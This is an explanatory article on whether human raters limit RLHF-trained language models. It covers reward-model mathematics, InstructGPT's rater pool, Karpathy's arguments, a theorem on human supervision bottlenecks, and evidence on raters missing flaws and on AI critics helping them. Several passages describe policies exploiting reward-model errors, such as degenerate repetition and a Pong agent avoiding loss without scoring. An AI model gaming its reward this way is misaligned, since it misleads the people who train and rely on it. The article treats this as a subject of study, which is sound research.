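# Do human raters limit what an RLHF-trained model can do?

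## How human ratings train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model towards answers that people prefer. A developer pays workers, called raters, to judge or compare model answers. The developer trains a second model on their choices to predict which answers they would favour, then trains the language model to produce more of those answers. OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, into an assistant that follows instructions. Coyne (2026) still calls RLHF the dominant way of tuning a model on human preferences in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

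Because ratings steer the training, raters might also limit what the resulting model can do. Whether they do depends on what a rating changes in the model, which takes some technical background to explain.

### From text to scores

Developers first train a network, without human raters, on a large collection of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The result is the base model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, the model acquires linguistic patterns, factual knowledge and reasoning abilities at this stage. But a base model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a request is not always a reply. For example, GPT-3 responded to a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece by producing three more requests for stories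 (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

Demonstrations address much of this. Raters write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. But good demonstrations are expensive, and Liu and colleagues point out that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer. Raters often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so in the next step they only compare answers.

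Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer says only "Jacob Zuma." The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, says the information dates from the model's last update, and advises the user to check a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The training record contains the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, but not the reason for it. The data would be the same whether the rater knew that Zuma left office in 2018, liked the longer answer, or liked the caution at its end.

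To turn such choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives each answer a hidden score r. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give A a 50 per cent chance of winning, a one-point lead gives it 73 per cent, and a two-point lead gives it 88 per cent. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice. Comparisons therefore show which answer raters prefer, but not whether either is good, since one answer could win even if both named the wrong president.

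The reward model supplies the scores. Developers often build it from a copy of the language model, replacing the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single number. They then train it to minimise the average of −log P(winner beats loser) over the recorded comparisons, so the loss is largest for pairs where it gives the winner a very low probability of winning. It can then score any answer to any prompt, including answers that no rater has seen.

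### Tuning the policy

The last step trains the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy at this stage. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely.

If developers maximised the score and nothing else, two things would go wrong. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy on that objective puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, which destroys variety even when the scores are perfect. And the scores are not perfect. A policy that drifts far from its starting point can exploit the reward model's errors instead of giving better answers. Developers therefore maximise

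average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where the starting model is usually the one that they trained on demonstrations. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. For each answer that the policy gives, one takes the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, and KL is the average of these. The number β sets the price of moving.

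This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write out along the same lines as Korbak and colleagues:

best probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the starting model gives the Zuma answer 80 per cent of the time and the Ramaphosa answer 20 per cent, and that the Ramaphosa answer scores two points higher. Its share rises to about 40 per cent with β at 2, 65 per cent with β at 1 and 93 per cent with β at 0.5. A two-point lead means that raters would pick that answer 88 per cent of the time. So a tuned policy can give the more popular answer more consistently than raters pick it, because tuning does not copy the rate at which they choose.

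In the formula, an answer's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. In theory this excludes very little, since a language model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability and a large enough reward can raise it. In practice the algorithm can only reinforce answers that the policy happens to produce. For InstructGPT, the assistant that OpenAI made from GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues drew 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt. An answer that the starting model gives once in a million tries will almost certainly not appear among eight, though what the policy learns on one prompt does carry over to others. Ouyang and colleagues also set β at 0.02, so a one-point lead in reward would in theory multiply the odds by exp(50), a 22-digit number. The formula is therefore best read as the direction in which training pushes the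 policy. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that practical algorithms only approximate the formula, and that the formula holds equally when the reward comes from an automatic check of correctness and no rater is involved.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to replace an answer's reward with β times the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. Putting that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula lets developers train the policy directly on the raters' comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

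### InstructGPT and its raters

InstructGPT remains a useful historical example because OpenAI published so much about the people involved. Raters wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The final step used only customers' prompts and the reward model's scores, with no new human labels.

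OpenAI screened and hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to do this work. Its researchers checked how often each candidate agreed with them when flagging sensitive content and ranking answers. They also graded the candidate's own replies to delicate prompts and asked for which topics or cultural groups the candidate felt able to recognise sensitive speech. They looked for 75 per cent agreement with their own labels and an average grade of 6 out of 7, but the cutoffs were soft and the final selection was subjective.

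The chosen raters gave the same judgement as one another 72.6 per cent of the time. This figure, inter-rater agreement, needs a baseline. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, notes that a rater who picks at random between two answers would reach 50 per cent. Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that it could have been. With chance at 50 per cent, 72.6 per cent becomes a kappa of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. (InstructGPT's raters could also declare ties, so 50 per cent is only a rough baseline for them.)

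The 72.6 per cent figure measures how often two raters agree, not how accurate a single rater is. If two raters choose independently, and each picks the more popular answer with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 72.6 per cent then implies a p of about 84 per cent. This estimate assumes that all comparisons are equally hard, which they are not. In the summarisation project, agreement ranged from about 65 per cent, for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons, to about 85 per cent. Agreement among the researchers was about 65 per cent on the hardest comparisons and about 95 per cent on comparisons they had discussed.

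*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) distinguishes agreement among raters, which shows that they are consistent, from agreement with experts, which developers use to decide which raters to keep. Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since raters who share a mistake agree with each other. Coyne adds that testing for agreement suits raters who stand in for the designers or report on matters of fact. When raters represent a population with varied views, a developer has no reason to expect much agreement.

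Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their model had merely learned the tastes of 40 people. They hired a second group of raters from the same vendors, without screening them, and took no training data from them. These held-out raters agreed with one another slightly more often than the training raters did (77.3 per cent of the time), and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues also split the training raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of unseen raters 69.6 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for raters whose choices they had trained on. The difference is small, and 72.4 per cent is close to the rate at which raters agreed with each other. However, all the raters came from the same two hiring platforms, so these are fairly weak tests of whether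 the results generalise.

Ouyang and colleagues report that the preferences came from a particular group of raters, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, and about three quarters were under 35. The researchers also influenced the ratings by writing the instructions and settling doubtful cases in a shared chat room, as did OpenAI's customers by supplying most of the prompts that raters ranked answers to. The researchers expressly do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. They also report that, to save money, they had only one rater judge most of the comparisons, so the data seldom show where a second rater would have disagreed.

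### What a cap could mean

The claim that raters limit a model can mean that they limit what it is able to do, what it does by default, or what training can reward. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another.

A language model gains most of its ability in pretraining, before anyone rates its answers. This makes it doubtful, as a general claim, that raters cap the tuned model's ability, meaning that no prompt could get anything from it beyond their competence. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described RLHF as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but did not readily show. It argued that tuning used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data of pretraining, too little to teach the model much that was new. Getting a model to use an ability it already has is usually called elicitation.

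The preference results fit that account. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, but only 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 was given a well-chosen prompt with examples before the request. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so part of InstructGPT's lead over plain GPT-3 must have come from drawing out abilities GPT-3 already had. OpenAI's argument depends on tuning being a small share of total training, and it weakens as that share grows. Tuning can also make a model worse at some tasks. Early versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and mixing pretraining text back into the training reduced these losses but didn't eliminate them.

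A cap on default behaviour limits what the model does when a user simply asks. Ratings strongly affect this behaviour, for better and worse. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a developer wants a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe, but certainly not to repeat it half of the time. A less happy example is InstructGPT's answer to a question about what happens if one fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, discussed the weight of the ball and the material of the pumpkin, and listed the pumpkin's complete destruction last among the likelier results. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. The model could produce the sensible answer, since its reply ended with it, and a user who demanded a single most likely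 outcome might well have got it.

A cap on reward concerns the training signal. The reward model learns what raters approve of, which can differ from what is good, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) stresses. If raters cannot tell two answers apart, their choices split evenly and the two answers get equal scores. The exponential in the formula for the optimum then multiplies the probabilities of both answers by the same factor, so the odds between them stay as they were in the starting model. If most raters favour the worse answer, tuning makes that answer more likely. A rising score also does not settle whether the model has improved, since *The Alignment Ceiling* argues that reward-model training, reward scores and performance on actual tasks often fail to move together.

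The South African question shows how the three can differ. Suppose none of the raters knew who governs the country. Their comparisons could not favour the right name, so the reward would depend on whatever else they noticed, perhaps length or a cautious tone. By default, the policy would still give whichever name pretraining had made more likely, but in a longer and more cautious sentence. If the base model had learned the right name from its training text, a user could probably still get it by rephrasing the question.

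## The view that a model can be no better than its raters

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher and former head of AI at Tesla, argued in two posts on X in 2024 that human judgement holds language models back. The posts imply different limits, because the August one is about what the reward measures and the November one is about whom the model imitates.

### Karpathy's two posts

*RLHF is just barely RL* (Karpathy, August 2024) compares RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. AlphaGo played games and learned from whether it won. Karpathy imagines training it on human feedback instead. Raters would look at pairs of board positions and say which they liked better. A reward model would learn to imitate the raters' impression, which he calls a "vibe check", from perhaps 100,000 comparisons, and the program would learn to play towards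 positions with high scores. He expects this to fail for two reasons. Raters may misjudge which positions lead to a win, and the program would soon find bad positions, unlike any in the comparisons, that happen to score very highly.

Karpathy argues that language models face both problems. The reward model scores what raters seem to like, which is a stand-in for whether the answer solves the problem. If training runs too long, the model may start answering many prompts by repeating the word "the", because the reward model happens to score that well. Developers can add such cases to the training data, but the model will find others, so they stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

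Only the first of these problems is about raters. No rater would prefer a string of "the", so that failure comes from a reward model that imitates raters badly. But even a perfect imitation would give a low score to a good move that the raters misjudge. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that AI agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience. They expect that training on an expert's prior judgement of whether an action is good will usually lead to "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance".

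Karpathy wrote in his November post, which Tencent News reprinted with the discussion below it, that asking an AI is roughly like asking "the average data labeler" on the internet. He gave the example of asking for the top ten sights in Amsterdam. A rater probably researched a similar question for 20 minutes and wrote a list, and the model learned to give that list. For a city that no rater covered, the model fills in similar sights from what it learned in pretraining. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means* quotes a further comment, in which he wrote that someone who asks a model how to run a government might as well pay "Mary from Ohio" $10 for half an hour of research under the company's 100-page labelling guide.

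In the post, Karpathy notes that companies hire skilled raters for code, mathematics and creative writing, so a user who asks about those subjects is in effect asking a skilled person. He also says the comparison isn't entirely true of models trained with reinforcement learning. In the discussion, he adds that physicians write and check medical answers, and that the mathematician Terence Tao has contributed training data. He doesn't think this makes a model as good as Tao, because the model may lack the underlying knowledge and reasoning.

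"Average" describes imitation better than it describes RLHF. One reader asked what would happen if 100 raters said an object was blue and 100 said it was yellow. Karpathy replied that the model would give each answer half of the time. Copying demonstrations has this effect, but preference tuning doesn't copy proportions in this way. When another reader suggested that RLHF could produce superhuman results, Karpathy set the limit much higher than the average rater. He wrote that, in principle, the best one can hope for is an answer that a panel of, say, the top ten experts would pick over any other, given enough time. He accepted that this is superhuman in a sense. Because the limit is on what people can recognise, it allows a model to write better answers than any of them could.

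Karpathy has since narrowed the November claim. In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, a video lecture from February 2025, he repeats that an ordinary chat model simulates a rater who follows the company's instructions. But he makes an exception for "thinking" models, which developers train with reinforcement learning on large sets of practice problems. These models find problem-solving strategies that nobody showed them, and he no longer considers their answers a simple imitation of a rater. He leaves open whether strategies learned on problems with checkable answers carry over to tasks such as creative writing. By December 2025, in a review of the year that Willison (2025) quotes, he was describing training on verifiable rewards, where an automatic check sets the score, as a major new stage.

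### The limit as a theorem

Karpathy argues from analogy, while Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) tries to prove a limit mathematically in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*. Each prompt has a target, such as the correct answer, that the developer wants but can't observe. The developer sees only a signal from people, which may be a label, a ranking, a demonstration or a text. The signal loses information about the target because people make random slips, have systematic preferences (for longer answers, for example), and sometimes give the same signal for different targets. For instance, a rater who can't follow a proof may give it the same mark whether or not it is valid.

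The argument uses the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. In words, processing a signal cannot add information about the thing that the signal describes. In symbols, with T for the target, S for the human signal and θ for the trained model:

I(T; θ) ≤ I(T; S)

I(T; S) is the mutual information between the target T and the signal S, or how much seeing S reduces one's uncertainty about T. Suppose one of two answers is right and each is equally likely to be. Learning which one is right gives one bit of information. A rating from someone who is right 80 per cent of the time gives about 0.28 bits, and no amount of computing power can extract more from it. But the inequality limits the model only if S covers all the ratings together. Five such ratings of the same pair give about 0.76 bits if the raters' errors are independent.

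The main theorem, which Rodriguez Dominguez calls Human-Bounded Intelligence, compares two kinds of error. A model's true error is its average loss measured against the target. Its human error is its average loss measured against the human signal, and this is what training reduces. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

1. All the information about the target that is available in training comes through people.
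2. With enough data, training reaches the lowest possible human error.
3. Every model with the lowest possible human error has a true error that is above the lowest possible true error by at least γ, where γ is greater than zero.

Write R for true error, R_min for its lowest possible value and f_n for the model trained on n examples. The theorem then states that

lim inf (R(f_n) − R_min) ≥ γ > 0

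In the long run, the gap does not shrink below γ, the error floor, however many examples people supply.

Rodriguez Dominguez also shows how the floor can fall. Suppose that developers add a second signal, A, such as the result of running a program, a retrieved document or the output of a tool. The total information is then

I(T; S, A) = I(T; S) + I(T; A | S)

where the last term is what A adds for someone who already has S. If it is positive, the floor can fall, and if A settles the target completely, the floor disappears. A person reading code may miss a bug that a test catches, for example. Rodriguez Dominguez expects less from another model's judgements, which may smooth out raters' random slips but add nothing fundamentally new.

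### What the assumptions already contain

By Assumption 2, training ends up at a model with the lowest possible human error. By Assumption 3, every such model is at least γ worse than the best, so the trained model is too. Assumption 3 therefore already contains most of what a sceptic would want proved, that following people's judgements leads to a model worse than the best. The rest of the proof shows that training reaches such a model.

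Whether Assumption 3 holds depends on the kind of error raters make. If 80 per cent of ratings favour the right answer on every question, a model that disagrees with as few ratings as possible will always give the right answer, so γ is zero even though a fifth of the ratings are wrong. But if 80 per cent of ratings favour the wrong answer on one question in ten, a model trained the same way will get all of those questions wrong, and γ is 10 percentage points.

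In the second case the theorem holds, but the model is still better than its raters. A single rating is wrong 26 per cent of the time (20 per cent on nine questions in ten and 80 per cent on the tenth), while the model is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The theorem shows only that the model falls short of perfection, so a positive floor doesn't establish that a model can be no better than its raters.

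The proof also does not use Assumption 1, so it would work equally well for any flawed training score, including a set of software tests that misses certain bugs. Assumption 1 matters for the interpretation because it makes the floor a limit set by people.

Rodriguez Dominguez restates the result in six mathematical frameworks, but not all of them add support. The version based on PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how well a model's training error predicts its later error, again assumes the gap. The RLHF version relies on the false claim that there is a loss whenever raters' bias differs from one policy to another. Suppose the best answer is worth three points and its only rival one point, and raters give the best answer an extra point because they like its style. This bias is uneven, but training on their scores still selects the best answer, whereas a bias large enough to reverse the order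 would do harm.

The causal version is more convincing because its minimum error rate follows from a limit on what people can distinguish, without any assumption about where training ends up. It assumes that for some questions the signal from people would look the same whichever of two answers was right. A learner with no other information cannot tell which is right, and more data of the same kind won't help. If one answer is right with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, the learner's error rate on those questions will be at least the smaller of p and 1 − p.

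Anahtarci (2026), in *NL-PAC*, derives a similar floor for labels that come from a language model instead of from people. An instruction to mark comments as toxic or safe might or might not cover sarcasm. If the labels would be the same under either reading, nobody can tell from them which one the developer meant. Anahtarci proves that the worst-case error is then at least half the share of inputs on which more than one label is admissible. If that share is 20 per cent, the worst-case error is at least 10 per cent at any sample size. Anahtarci distinguishes this from ordinary label noise, where the question is settled but some of the answers are wrong. The measured values apply only to the model and prompt tested, and they are sensitive to wording. One prompt to a small Qwen model produced a positive floor, but a paraphrase of it produced none.

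An earlier theorem gets its floor from the amount of information that people can convey. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats feedback as a channel with two stages, in which people first form a judgement and then express it, and the narrower stage sets the capacity C. In the simplest case there are M equally likely targets and the learner has to name the right one. With C in bits, the chance of error is at least

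1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 possible targets and a capacity of 4 bits, the learner will be wrong at least half of the time. More labels don't help unless they increase how much information people convey about the target. Unlike Assumption 3, Cao's bound doesn't assume that people's best answer is wrong. But the minimum error rate depends on the capacity C and the number of targets M, so a developer would need estimates of both to know whether the bound matters in practice.

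### Whether pretraining text counts

The theorem can describe real language models only if Assumption 1 covers pretraining. Rodriguez Dominguez counts curated text as human supervision, alongside labels and rankings. In an interview that Willison excerpts, Karpathy similarly describes pretraining as imitation of humans and of the data they have put on the internet.

Counting pretraining text as part of the human signal makes Assumption 1 more plausible, but the theorem then no longer limits the model to what its raters know. The signal now includes textbooks, scientific papers and records of measurements, most of which the raters have never read. If no rater knew the name of the South African president, the name would still have come "through people". If pretraining text is left out, the theorem is about raters again, but Assumption 1 is false for any model tuned from a base model. How much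 a model can draw on pretraining when its labels are poor is an empirical question.

This is also hard to reconcile with the paper's treatment of retrieval, which Rodriguez Dominguez lists among the non-human signals that can lower the floor. An encyclopedia article would then count as human supervision when a model learns from it in pretraining, but as a non-human signal when the model looks it up later.

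### The experiments

Rodriguez Dominguez first trained three small reward models on a public set of human preferences, using 1,000 comparisons for training and 300 for testing. Each run was repeated three times. The "hybrid" versions mixed in a score from TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, based on the probability it assigned to each answer. A further experiment used between 2,000 and 16,000 training comparisons. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons on which each version picked the answer raters had preferred. For 1,000 comparisons, the hybrid figure is the best of several mixtures.

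| Reward model | 1,000: human only | 1,000: hybrid | 8,000: human only | 8,000: hybrid | 16,000: human only | 16,000: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 39.9 | 45.8 | 42.9 | 42.7 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 43.3 | 44.0 | 44.6 | 43.0 | 44.1 | 44.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 44.1 | 46.5 | 44.4 | 42.8 | 45.7 | 46.5 |

Every figure is below the 50 per cent expected from chance. Reversing all of BERT-tiny's choices at 1,000 comparisons would have raised its accuracy to about 60 per cent, which suggests a fault in the set-up. Rodriguez Dominguez concludes that hybrids match or beat human-only training at every scale, but at 8,000 comparisons human-only training did slightly better for all three models. TinyLlama's score is also a model's judgement, a kind of signal that should add little according to the theory. The test counts whatever raters preferred as correct, so its results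 can't show that raters' preferences fall short of some independent truth.

A test on artificial data with a known target has a similar problem. Accuracy rose from 49.3 per cent with human-style supervision alone to only 51.0 per cent without it, although other measures of error fell sharply.

The clearest result comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Rodriguez Dominguez paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, both written by the language model Mistral-7B. The score that stood for human judgement picked the correct one 69.6 per cent of the time. An equal mixture of that score and a check against the answer key picked it 98.3 per cent of the time. The check alone reached 100 per cent, but it had to, because the answer key also defined which solution was correct. A test on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, was circular in the same way, because passing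 the code's tests was both the added signal and the definition of working code. A reward model for style stood for human judgement there. It did no better than chance at picking working code (48.1 per cent), and mixing in the test results did not change that figure. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes this to the way the two scores were put on a common scale.

These experiments show that an answer key identifies correct answers better than an imperfect score does. None of them trains a language model on people's ratings and then compares the model's answers with what those people could judge or write themselves.

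## The view that raters can recognise better work than they could produce

People who deny that raters cap a model's ability usually start from the difference between writing an answer and choosing one. If choosing takes less skill, a model that learns from raters' choices can outperform one that copies their writing, and may outperform the raters themselves. Karpathy's panel of top experts depends on the same difference, because the experts only have to pick the best answer.

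Suppose, for illustration, that a rater and a model each write a good answer 20 per cent of the time. If the rater always recognises a good answer, they can pick one from eight of the model's drafts 83 per cent of the time, because the chance that all eight are bad is 0.8⁸, or 17 per cent.

The gain shrinks if the rater judges less well. With two drafts, both are good 4 per cent of the time and exactly one is good 32 per cent of the time. If the rater picks the good draft with probability q when there is only one, the chosen draft is good with probability

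0.04 + 0.32q

If a model writes two independent drafts, each with a 20 per cent chance of being good, a rater who always recognises the better one will end up with a good draft 36 per cent of the time. For a less reliable rater, let q be the chance of picking the good draft when only one is good. The figure is about 30 per cent when q is 0.8 and about 14 per cent when q is 0.3. When q is 0.5 it is 20 per cent, the same as taking the first draft unread. So the argument holds only if the model sometimes produces good answers and raters can pick them out more often than not.

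### From a backflip to Llama 2

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out to train agents on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. Their best-known example is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips. A person would struggle to demonstrate a backflip by steering the robot's joints, and it is unclear how to write a formula that rewards one. So the researchers watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and chose the clip they preferred from each pair. A reward model learned from their choices while the robot practised. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and do it again.

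The researchers supplied at most 225 bytes of information in that hour, about as much as a couple of sentences of plain text. For each of the nine hundred pairs, they could prefer either clip, call the two equal or decline to compare them, so a judgement carried at most two bits. The robot learned to move its joints by trial and error in the simulator, and the people judging it didn't need to understand how. This makes the backflip a favourable case, because a language model answering a history question has no simulator to practise in.

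A later experiment suggests that human judgement wasn't the main obstacle to harder stunts. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), the robot Hopper learned a double backflip from 300 comparisons. A person can see two flips as easily as one, but the reward model has to track how many times the robot has turned. The robot failed to learn the double backflip with a reward model that scored each moment separately.

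Christiano and colleagues also found cases where recognition was harder. On the Atari game Qbert, an agent trained on contractors' choices between short clips never learned to beat the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing to judge. On Pong, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, and some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. A program that knew the true score made the choices in that test, so poor judgement can't explain the failure. The reward model had never been trained on the kind of play that the agent later arrived at. Raters' ability to recognise good work is therefore of limited use unless they keep judging the model's current output.

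OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* applied the method to text. Raters compared summaries of Reddit posts, and OpenAI trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on their choices. Raters preferred this model's summaries to those written by the posts' own authors 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the human-written summaries.

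Longer summaries explain part of this success, but after the researchers adjusted for length, raters still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the human-written ones about 65 per cent of the time. Raters gave the model's summaries full marks 45 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent for the human-written summaries.

However, the people who wrote the summaries were not the people who judged them, and a quick summary added to a Reddit post isn't hard to improve on. Human-written references can be surprisingly weak. On a collection of news articles, raters in the same project preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary that came with it, and the researchers generally agreed with them. The Reddit result shows that a model can write better summaries than the people it first imitated, but the researchers did not compare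 its summaries with careful ones written by its own raters.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open language models, states this view directly. Many of Meta's researchers at first preferred to train on written demonstrations. They came to think that a model trained this way learns from annotators' poor work as well as their good work, and that the best annotators' writing ability limits its performance. When annotators compare answers instead, the researchers argue, the model can produce answers that even the best annotators would not have written, and annotators can still judge which is better. They compare this to art, which people can appreciate and criticise without being artists.

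Meta's researchers also suggest that RLHF is the fundamental reason language models write better than human annotators on some tasks, but they don't test this conjecture. Pretraining is an obvious alternative explanation, since the base model has learned from far more good prose than any annotator has written. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train one copy of the same base model with supervised fine-tuning and another with RLHF, then compare the results with the raters' own best work.

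### What raters miss

Recognition only helps if raters notice what is wrong with an answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Raters saw a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, a question about it (such as what a story's setting is) and a short summary that answered the question. They had to list every flaw they could find in the summary. They had no time limit, and the researchers asked them to spend long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90 per cent of the time.

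Another rater had written some of the summaries to include a flaw that was hard to detect, and had recorded what it was. Raters working alone found the flaw 27 per cent of the time, with a standard error of five percentage points.

Raters working alone criticised 54 per cent of the summaries that a model wrote. When raters also saw criticisms from a model, they criticised 78 per cent, and their average score for the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody had a list of the true flaws, but if the extra criticisms were sound, raters working alone had found no fault in about three in ten of the flawed summaries. Many of the extra criticisms were minor, though, and Saunders and colleagues describe some as nit-picking.

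Casper and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people miss more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. The results do suggest a miss rate that high for planted flaws, but people wrote those summaries and planted the flaws in them. A model's ordinary mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

It also matters why raters missed the flaws. Casper and colleagues distinguish mistakes caused by limited time or attention, which better practice can reduce, from tasks that people judge badly even with full information and plenty of time. They count the second as a fundamental limit of RLHF and put this experiment in that category. But the summaries look more like the first. Saunders and colleagues say the task isn't hard for people and takes them up to about ten minutes. They also told raters to read only as much of the passage as they needed, and a rater who skips a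 paragraph can't know that the summary left out its main point.

Choosing between two answers is easier than listing every flaw in them, because a rater only has to notice enough to tell which is worse. But a rater can still miss the only error that makes one answer worse.

### Whether an AI critic repairs the judgement

One remedy is to have a model point out possible errors to the rater. It relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks ChatGPT for a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called /safedir. ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with the name of that directory. A critic model points out that a user could get around the check by giving another directory a similar name. A file in /safedir-copy, for instance, would pass.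 A reviewer could easily miss this problem, but needs only a moment to confirm it once someone has mentioned it.

In the summarisation experiment, raters found 27 per cent of the planted flaws without help and 45 per cent with help from a model, which means they still missed more than half. The help did not seem to make them accept many more false criticisms. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71 per cent of the criticisms valid when raters had help and 73 per cent when they did not.

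McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, ran a harder test on computer code. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review ChatGPT's code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them, so that the errors were known in advance. Other contractors then reviewed the code without help. These reviewers came from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece.

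Both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that the contractors wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. They think the second reason is that contractors lacked some knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and the third is that some bugs were difficult. Contractors who compared the reviews without knowing who had written them preferred the models' reviews more than 80 per cent of the time for inserted bugs, and 63 per cent of the time for bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and a rater had already caught.

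The researchers also gave some contractors CriticGPT's comments to delete, edit or add to. These contractors wrote more complete reviews than those who worked without help. They also reported more trivial or imaginary problems, though fewer than CriticGPT did alone. An imaginary bug can harm training as much as a missed one, since it may lead a rater to mark down correct code. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance between missed and imaginary bugs would produce the best model.

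CriticGPT also found errors in answers already used to train ChatGPT. The researchers ran it on answers, most of them not about code, that a first rater had marked as flawless. Where it flagged a problem, contractors who read its criticism agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate exercise, second raters who saw no criticism marked down 6 per cent of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The difference overstates the benefit of the critic's explanations, because the 24 per cent figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

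The evidence that people can judge the criticisms themselves is weaker. Contractors agreed more often about which review was better when they had a description of the bug, and critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse. In the summarisation project, raters agreed about which of two criticisms was more helpful about 75 per cent of the time, no more often than they agreed about which of two summaries was better. We would expect more agreement about criticisms if they were much easier to judge than answers.

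Saunders and colleagues first tried using criticisms to help raters choose between two answers, which is closer to what RLHF asks of them. They counted a choice as correct if it matched the combined view of five unaided raters. Criticisms written by people made a single rater significantly more accurate on this measure, but the improvement from a model's criticisms was too small to distinguish from noise.

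Neither team tested whether training an assistant on the improved ratings made it better. McAleese and colleagues assume it would, but warn that critics could introduce their own consistent biases. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. A current model would probably make a better critic, while the figures for people working alone are less likely to change.

### Whether experts judge better

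Another remedy is to hire raters who know more. How much this helps depends on what the original raters lacked. Sometimes they lack only a clear idea of what the developer wants. In an OpenAI project before the Reddit one, raters tended to prefer summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the resulting model wrote summaries that the raters rated highly but the researchers thought fairly poor. For the Reddit project, the researchers trained the lay raters, answered their questions and gave them regular feedback. Raters then agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

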